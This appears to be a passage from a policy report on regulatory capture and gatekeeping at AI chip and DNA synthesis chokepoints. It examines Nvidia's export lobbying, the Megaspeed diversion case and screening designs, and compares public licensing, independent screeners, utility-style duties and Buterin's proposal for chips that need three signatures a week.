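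The arrangement has legal problems too. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported goods because it depended on the goods' value and did not fairly match the port services the exporter used. The Export Control Reform Act also prohibits fees for considering a licence application.

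The later deal partly avoids the constitutional problem. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the January rule requires laboratory tests in the United States, so the chips enter the country on their way to China. Trump ordered a 25 per cent import duty on chips of this kind the same week. The tests have a good security purpose, since they stop Nvidia from being the only judge of its own specifications, and they also allow customs officers to collect the duty.

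Hardly anyone is well placed to challenge the payment in court. Nvidia could, but it would risk the licences it had just obtained. Chinese buyers and worried members of the public would struggle to show that the payment itself had injured them in a way a court could remedy.

The H20 deal raised very little money because China discouraged its companies from buying the chip. The precedent may matter more, because foreign governments that have followed American controls for security reasons, as the Netherlands did with ASML's machines, now have grounds to ask whether Washington would waive the same controls for a fee.

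### Megaspeed

A customer can also influence the firm that is supposed to check it. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that grew out of a Chinese games business, rents out computing power. In October 2025, *The New York Times* reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia products and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Megaspeed said it obeyed the law, and Nvidia said it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips.

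The case became a scandal in November 2026, when Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive became public. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect the executive of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had not believed she was a spy, had never given her confidential information and had received no government warning about her. He also said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

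Nvidia did not know about the relationship, which is the important fact for its role as a gatekeeper. Huang testified on 3 December that he "did not volunteer" his affairs to the board, and that the board had not asked him directly until recently. A director or manager with a personal tie to a customer would normally disclose it and leave decisions about that customer to others, but Nvidia could not arrange this for a tie it did not know about.

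A chief executive's friendship with a customer can affect screening even if he never mentions the customer. An employee who knows of the friendship may hesitate to report a warning sign or recommend stopping a large order. But if nobody on the compliance team knew about it, Huang could have influenced the sales only by intervening himself, and no public evidence shows that he did.

Senators from both parties were hostile. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the committee, asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology without "perpetual oversight". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of risking national security for profit and repeatedly lying to the public and investors (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia maintained after the hearing that it had complied with export law. A Justice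 Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

The department has nevertheless subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*). At the hearing, Huang said that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including affiliates it had learned about from recent news reports. Nvidia's earlier checks had therefore missed part of the customer's structure, perhaps because Megaspeed hid these affiliates or because Nvidia did not look hard enough.

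Huang also told senators that smuggling happens further down the supply chain, after other companies have built Nvidia's chips into computers. This is a reasonable explanation for many smuggled chips, but a weaker one in the case of a buyer whose purchases Nvidia had already looked into.

Nvidia's organisation created another conflict of interest. Teter oversees the company's legal, lobbying and compliance operations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026). Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had named Teter as the executive with whom "the buck stops" on export compliance. Teter is therefore responsible both for stopping doubtful sales and for persuading Washington to allow more sales. Many companies give their general counsel both jobs, and one lawyer can do both honestly. But if that lawyer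 finds serious diversion, the finding weakens the company's lobbying case that existing controls are enough.

Nvidia's new chief compliance officer may reduce this conflict if the post is really independent of lobbying and sales. According to ABC News, lawmakers said Teter's testimony to the House differed from Huang's. It is therefore still unclear who made the important decisions about Megaspeed.

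### Would compulsory screening protect big DNA companies?

The main worry about compulsory DNA screening is the kind of capture Stigler described, in which established firms welcome a rule that burdens newcomers. The largest suppliers already screen, and several of them want a law requiring it. A small company would then have to buy or install software, train staff and pay somebody to review difficult orders.

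Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, find this worry "largely unpersuasive". Hovde and Weathers work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and Franz is a visiting fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). They point out that free screening tools exist and that many companies already screen because they serve researchers with federal grants. Nearly all the suppliers and customers they interviewed said the biggest burden of screening was not knowing how much was enough. A uniform standard would remove some of that uncertainty.

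Hovde and colleagues also base their argument on market structure. About four companies, Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher, control a significant part of the bulk business, where size already gives them an advantage. Dozens of smaller firms make longer or more difficult sequences and compete on what they can build. These products are expensive to make, so screening adds relatively little to their price. Many of the small firms also work closely with each customer and learn what the DNA is for. Hovde and colleagues would let young companies briefly document this "built-in screening" instead of running an automated system like a large supplier's.

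This is convincing for the cost of software but less so for the cost of staff. The report says that human review needs highly skilled people and can be costly. A specialist who costs $150,000 a year would take up 0.03 per cent of sales at a company that sells $500 million a year, but 7.5 per cent at one that sells $2 million. Hovde and colleagues suggest that screening may be more cost-effective in the United States than in Britain because larger American companies can spread fixed costs over more orders. Critics fear that a law would increase this advantage.

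Three of the four leading bulk suppliers, IDT, GenScript and Thermo Fisher (through its subsidiary GeneArt), also have links to the founding of the industry's own code. NIST now sets the standard for federally funded buyers, so it matters a good deal which software it verifies, because free tools will not help a small company if only expensive ones pass.

A law would also benefit other businesses. Hovde and colleagues expect it to create demand for screening software and to move American orders away from cheap Chinese suppliers that do not meet the standard, and they present both effects as advantages. A Chinese supplier could keep its American customers by screening properly, and an unscreened order is dangerous wherever the supplier is, which weakens the objection that losing Chinese competition amounts to protectionism.

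The public case for screening synthetic DNA orders is strong. Hovde and colleagues cite a British analysis that found £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 of cost, and an estimate that a fifth of orders still go unscreened. A law can serve the public and also help large firms, so it makes sense to design it with small firms in mind. For example, officials could pay for shared expert review, or adopt Hovde and colleagues' proposal for a secure list of institutions already registered to handle dangerous pathogens, so that suppliers need not investigate each one from scratch.

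### Large clouds and neoclouds

American chip rules have given large cloud companies advantages before. The AI Diffusion Rule offered a general permission to install chips around the world, on conditions that suited companies with large data centres at home. But Microsoft publicly criticised the rule for limiting how many chips customers in many friendly countries could get, which would be surprising if Microsoft had arranged it.

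Large cloud providers lobby on chip exports when they stand to gain. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for scarce processors. Nvidia opposed the bill and won. Companies at different chokepoints often want opposite things, so one of them may expose or block another's attempt to turn a rule to its own advantage.

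The exemption for American companies in the BIS rule of November 2026 helps Amazon and Microsoft against local competitors in countries such as Malaysia. But it also helps CoreWeave, a much smaller American neocloud, so the rule divides companies by nationality, not size. A plausible reason is that the government can question and punish an American company much more easily than a Malaysian one.

Nvidia's tracking requirement and its 51 per cent rule also fall more heavily on smaller foreign providers, but concern about diversion explains these rules better than an attempt to protect the largest clouds. Nvidia probably wouldn't want to weaken neoclouds in general, because they depend largely on its chips, while Amazon and Google design their own AI chips. Nvidia has also invested in CoreWeave, a neocloud.

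### Which cases pass the test

| Case | Did policy move away from the public interest? | Did the party that gained bring this about? | Capture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and export rules, 2025 to January 2026 | Probably, by the government's own earlier standard | It tried to, and plausibly helped | Yes, narrowly, and in the weak form |
| Government share of chip revenue | Yes, revenue became a reason to approve sales | The government did, for the Treasury | No, but a misuse of the rule |
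| Megaspeed and Nvidia's checks | Unknown | Unknown | Not shown |
| DNA companies and compulsory screening | No | Large suppliers support a law | No |
| American clouds and foreign neoclouds | Not shown | No public evidence | Not shown |

Only Nvidia's influence on export rules meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, and a reasonable person could disagree. After intense lobbying, the government twice relaxed its controls in the direction Nvidia wanted, without explaining why the risk had fallen. The test requires only that the industry's action could have caused part of the change, so the role of the trade talks with China does not rule out capture. But if Huang is right that selling older chips keeps China dependent on American technology, the changes served the public interest and there was no capture. Any capture was weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the controls still kept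 Nvidia's best chips out of lawful trade with China. Since then, officials have issued the remote-access rule and Congress has moved towards tighter laws, so any influence Nvidia had was far from complete.

The revenue deals depart more clearly from the purpose of export control, but the money goes to the Treasury, not to a private interest. Nvidia gained the right to sell, and that gain is already counted in the case about its lobbying. This judgment would change if investigators found that officials had profited personally. Senior Democrats on two congressional committees opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia after Huang resigned, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*, but they have published no such finding.

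In the Megaspeed case, Huang's testimony shows that he kept a relationship from his board, which is a serious conflict of interest if it overlapped with decisions about Megaspeed. It does not show that Nvidia was more lenient with Megaspeed than with other buyers, or that Megaspeed used the relationship to obtain chips. Nvidia's sales records could help settle both points, particularly if they show that staff approved Megaspeed despite warning signs that had stopped sales to other customers. Scott said at the hearing that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter. His committee has also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, whose department licenses Nvidia's exports, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

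## Alternatives to leaving the decision with the supplier

Better checks at Nvidia might have exposed Megaspeed's full structure sooner, but they would not satisfy people who think no small group should be able to cut others off. One of the best known is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

### The decentralist objection

Checks on a few suppliers can spare everyone else the surveillance that Bostrom imagined. Decentralists answer that such checks also give those firms, and whoever controls them, the power to cut anyone off. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin warned about "centralized choke points", whose operators can gather information, manipulate outcomes or shut particular people out. He was writing about software, but ASML and TSMC are in a similar position. He also complained that too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and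 opaque power" and trust it to behave well.

Buterin ran nine online polls asking whether people would rather see one group monopolise highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or see it delayed by ten years for everyone. He varied the platform and the monopolist, which could be a company, a government or a multinational body. A majority preferred delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven. The polls were small, and most respondents were presumably his own followers. The question was also about monopolising a technology, which is more drastic than a supplier refusing some customers.

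A later essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026), adds a moral argument in response to the American writer Scott Alexander, who wants safety-minded AI companies to stay ahead of careless ones and use their lead to make AI safe. Buterin applies one of Alexander's own older ideas, that reasoned debate is an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. By this test, cutting off supplies is closer to violence, because a refusal by ASML would be just as effective if the motive were to ruin an honest chipmaker.

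In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin prefers to make attacks less harmful, for example with air filters, faster vaccines and more secure computers. He also favours legal liability for harm done with AI, preferably for users. He worries that making companies further up the chain liable encourages them to monitor their customers, drop them or lock out whole regions, as banks have done. But he accepts that some users could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Fines on DNA companies have the same weakness.

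The main reply to the decentralists is that the bottleneck exists whether or not anyone uses it for safety. ASML would be the only maker of EUV machines even if no government had asked it to refuse a sale. If governments stopped using that position for security, the company or a later government could still use it for profit or politics. Buterin's experience with Ethereum supports this reply, and he doubts that markets spread control by themselves. One program, Prysm, once ran more than 70 per cent of the network, and its share fell below 45 per cent only because people deliberately worked to reduce it.

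The reply works well for lithography machines but less well for DNA. Dozens of companies sell DNA, so a law that makes all of them refuse the same orders creates most of the bottleneck. Even where a bottleneck already exists, using it for safety can add new means of control, as Nvidia did when it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Who decides therefore matters, and there are at least four ways to take some or all of the decision away from the supplier.

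### A public office decides

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene of 1,500 letters that resembles part of a dangerous virus. The DNA company's software flags the order, and the company sends the sequence and the customer's details to a government office. An official checks the laboratory's biosafety approval, asks what the gene is for and decides whether the company fills the order.

Governments already make this kind of decision in some cases. The Dutch government decides on ASML's export licences. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before it can receive any of the most dangerous pathogens or toxins, and officials must authorise each transfer in advance. A government office that decided on DNA orders would mostly extend this system from complete viral genomes to smaller pieces.

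The main objection to having officials decide is delay. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), companies can deliver short strands within 24 hours in many parts of the world and gene-length DNA in about a week. If officials took 90 days, the normal limit for an American export licence, a one-week order would take about fourteen weeks.

Officials could review only the orders that suppliers flag. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, flag 1 per cent of them, and an official needs two hours for each flagged order. That makes 20,000 hours a year, or about 12 full-time staff. A small office could probably decide most cases in days if it had enough specialists. It would still depend on the suppliers' software, since it could not review an order that nobody flagged. A supplier might also quietly reject doubtful customers to avoid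 the paperwork, so customers would need a right to apply to the office directly.

Buterin's deeper worry is that governments may be the source of the danger. He expects them to exempt their own armed forces, and companies that work closely with them, from any safety rules they pass. A licensing office might refuse a university the DNA that a military laboratory receives without question. Governments can also have financial motives, as the US government's share of Nvidia's Chinese sales shows. The best answer is that voters can replace a government but not Nvidia's board, and officials can be required to give reasons and keep records.

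### An independent body screens

A non-profit body could check orders instead, since it would not lose a sale by objecting and would not be part of a government. Two organisations already do part of this work for DNA orders.

SecureDNA is a Swiss foundation that grew out of research by biologists and cryptographers at MIT and elsewhere. Donors fund it, so suppliers can use its screening system for free. Its own board runs it, under the public supervision that Swiss law requires for foundations of this kind. One of its founders is Kevin Esvelt, whose laboratory was linked to the 2024 test with disguised influenza fragments. The test is still good evidence, though he also helped create one of the remedies.

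If the university laboratory's supplier uses SecureDNA, software on the supplier's computers cuts the gene into overlapping 30-letter pieces (1,471 of them for a 1,500-letter gene). The software disguises each piece cryptographically and sends it to SecureDNA's servers, which compare it with a similarly disguised list of dangerous sequences. This keeps the customer's design hidden from SecureDNA and the list hidden from the supplier. If a piece matches, the supplier gets a warning and decides what to do. A customer permitted to work on a particular pathogen can attach a digital certificate so that its order passes.

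The other organisation is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) set it up, and NTI's *New International Biosecurity Organization Launched to Safeguard Bioscience* describes it as independent and based in Geneva. IBBIS offers a free, open-source screening program called the Common Mechanism, or Commec. A supplier can run it on its own computers, so IBBIS doesn't need to see the order, and the supplier again makes the final decision.

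IBBIS also relies on donations. On the crowdfunding site Manifund, it sought between $206,000 and $420,500 for the next year's work on Commec. Even the higher amount is less than the US price of one Nvidia B300 server. The small budget makes Commec cheap to support, but it also means a few donors could decide whether anyone maintains it.

Neither organisation is yet an independent judge of orders. To become one, it would need the power to tell a supplier to refuse an order, staff to investigate customers, and an agreed list of what is dangerous. EBRC held workshops in 2024 with suppliers, researchers and officials, who thought a common database would make screening more consistent. They could not agree on who should choose its contents, pay for it and keep it up to date, or on how widely to share it. A list that many people can inspect is easier to correct, but it may also help an attacker.

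The most serious objection to an independent body is that it may answer only to its board and donors. A mistake in a shared list would also affect every supplier at once. Supporters can reply that outsiders can test such a body more easily than dozens of separate companies. EBRC found that suppliers could not measure how well their screening worked, and it recommended that a trusted third party run regular assessments. The new American policy gives much of that testing to NIST.

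This design is harder to apply to chips, because a processor's specifications contain no information about its buyer. The January 2026 rule on H200 exports uses independent laboratories, but only to measure the chips' performance.

### The firm decides under a utility's duties

Lawmakers could also leave the decision with the supplier but limit how it decides, much as they do for electricity companies. A cloud provider, for example, would have to publish its rules, apply them equally to similar customers and answer requests by a deadline. If it refused a customer, it would have to give reasons, and the customer could appeal to an outside body. Auditors would regularly check a sample of the provider's decisions for mistakes, including sales it should have refused.

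Equal treatment matters because cloud providers often have business interests in their customers beyond selling them cloud services. Ramzanali points out that the parent companies of the biggest providers can supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the same customer. A provider could cite security to refuse a competing AI company when its real reason was commercial. Ramzanali's plan for American legislation includes neutrality requirements, easier movement of data between clouds, separation of cloud services from other businesses, and know-your-customer checks. Neutrality and customer checks are compatible if a provider may treat customers differently only for published security reasons.

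The model of an order from earlier in the report helps to show how these duties would change a provider's decisions. Let *r* be the expected cost to the firm of defending a refusal, including appeals and any penalty for refusing wrongly. The firm now refuses only when

*p* × *d* × *F* > *m* + *r*

In the earlier cloud example, the expected penalty was $3,000 and the profit $2,000, so the provider wrongly refused an honest-looking customer. If defending the refusal cost more than $1,000, the provider would serve that customer. But for a customer with a 1 in 100 chance of being illicit, the expected penalty would be $30,000, and the provider would still refuse. A moderate *r* therefore mainly protects low-risk customers. It would not stop the dangerous DNA order, which the supplier was already willing to fill.

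Europe has tried something similar with banks. The EU's Payment Accounts Directive of 2014 gives people who live legally in the Union a right to a basic bank account. A bank must normally open the account or refuse within ten working days. If it refuses, it must explain how to complain and give its reasons in writing, unless security or money-laundering rules forbid disclosing them. The directive covers only consumers, but France also lets businesses that a bank has turned away ask the central bank to choose a bank for them.

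These rules show that lawmakers can combine a right to service with security checks, but the combination might not work for AI chips, where one bad customer can do more harm than a person with a basic bank account. Published rules might also help smugglers prepare convincing answers. A provider could keep some warning signs confidential, as long as the auditors and the appeal body could see them.

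Lawmakers have usually reserved the duties of a utility for monopolies or services that people cannot do without. The three biggest cloud companies have 61 per cent of their market, slightly less than the 63 per cent that Ramzanali gives for the three biggest American passenger airlines. The case for treating the cloud companies as utilities therefore depends heavily on how hard it is for customers to switch. TSMC, which has most of the foundry market, is a stronger candidate. But an American legislature could not easily give a Taiwanese company's Malaysian customers a right of appeal, so Taiwan would probably have to do it.

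### Chips that need three signatures a week

Buterin proposes dividing control so that no single company or government has it. If a Malaysian company bought a large AI server under his scheme, nobody would have to ask what the server was for. Each processor would contain a secure component that let it keep running only if it received a new digital signature every week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have to have no military ties.

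The same signatures work for every chip, so the bodies cannot keep one customer's chips running while stopping another's. If one body refuses to sign, all the chips stop within about a week. Buterin wants the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years if very advanced AI starts to become dangerous. He would exempt consumer devices, and he thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage governments from adding them later.

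In March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centres, Vitalik Buterin said that the ability to cut computing power would be better, as Basu (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data*. He also prefers this to export controls, which he sees as trusting one side and not the other.

The scheme addresses the fear that somebody will use a switch against selected enemies, but it cannot replace customer screening, because the three bodies could not stop a smuggler without also stopping every hospital and university that uses the same kind of chip. Nvidia's security objection to kill switches also applies to the scheme.

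Requiring all three signatures makes accidental shutdowns more likely. Suppose each body fails to sign one week in 1,000, perhaps because of a technical fault, and the failures are independent. At least one signature would then be missing about once every six years. If any two signatures were enough, an accidental shutdown would require two bodies to fail in the same week, which would happen about once every 6,400 years. But then one worried body could no longer stop the chips by itself. The bodies could also sign several weeks in advance to allow for faults, though a deliberate pause would then take longer to begin.

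No one is known to have tried the scheme on AI chips, but people have divided control over other important systems. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, protects the master key for the internet's address system with cards that it gives to volunteers from different countries. Several volunteers must be present before anyone can use the key. In February 2020, a broken safe lock delayed a signing ceremony by a few days. Users noticed nothing because ICANN had prepared signatures months ahead, a margin that a weekly system would not have.

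The switch would also take years to become effective because existing processors lack the component. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, old chips stayed in use and every new chip had the component, chips without it would still provide an eighth of all computing power after three years. Their share would fall below a tenth only in the fourth year. Buterin calls the idea a temporary measure because he thinks that what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

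His plan also depends on chokepoint firms. Nvidia, TSMC and Chinese manufacturers would all have to build the component into nearly every advanced processor, which is easier to arrange when there are fewer manufacturers. A decentralist who supports the scheme therefore accepts that the bottleneck can be useful if several bodies control it.

Buterin has since suggested dividing control over AI models as well. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes a "transparent sandbox" in which organisations in different countries would each hold part of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), so that no single organisation had the whole model.

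### Comparing the designs

In the table, E marks a judgement based mainly on experience with that design or a very similar one, and A marks one based mainly on argument. "Secrecy" refers to how well each design protects customers' information and keeps useful details from attackers.

| | Present practice | Public office | Independent screener | Utility duties | Split signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
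| Speed | Days for DNA, minutes for some cloud accounts (E) | Up to 90 days for a US export licence (E) | Fast for software checks, slower for customer checks (A) | Refusals take longer (A) | No wait for customers, about a week to stop all chips (A) |
| Expertise | Strong on products, weaker on customers (E) | Often depends on firms for information (E) | Strong on DNA, weak on chip buyers (A) | As at present, with outside auditors (A) | Signers judge the general danger, not customers (A) |
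| Secrecy | Firms see sensitive customer data (E) | The state sees it too (E) | Encryption can hide DNA orders (E) | Reasons may help evaders (A) | Needs no customer data (A) |
| Error | Bad orders get through, wrongful refusals go uncounted (E) | No lost profit to distort decisions, but delays hurt honest buyers (A) | More consistent, but one gap affects everyone (A) | Fewer wrongful refusals, perhaps more bad sales (A) | One mistake can stop everyone (A) |
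| Legitimacy | Weak when the firm writes the rule (A) | Strong at home, weaker abroad (A) | Depends on who appoints the board (A) | Stronger if a legislature sets the duties (A) | Depends on which bodies sign (A) |
| Accountability | Refused customers rarely have an appeal (E) | Reasons and an appeal, but little court review in the US (E) | Mainly to the board and donors (A) | Reasons and an outside appeal, as with basic bank accounts (E) | Unclear who would review a shutdown (A) |
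| Openness to capture | Sales can influence checks (A) | Open to lobbying and revenue deals (E) | Donors or suppliers may gain influence (A) | Firms may win over the regulator (A) | One captured body can stop the chips, but all three must agree to keep them running (A) |

Most of the evidence concerns present practice and public licensing, so those columns list more known faults. The newer designs may look better partly because nobody has used them long enough to find their faults. Some E marks also rest on a single industry. Encrypted screening, for example, works for DNA, but there is no equivalent for checking who owns a cloud customer.

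Governments can combine the designs, as the new American DNA policy does by setting public standards and letting private suppliers make the decisions about customers. Lawmakers could require suppliers to give reasons for those decisions and grant customers a right of appeal, without moving the decisions to a new office. They could also require audits of refused orders, which would produce the first good figures on how often suppliers turn away honest customers.
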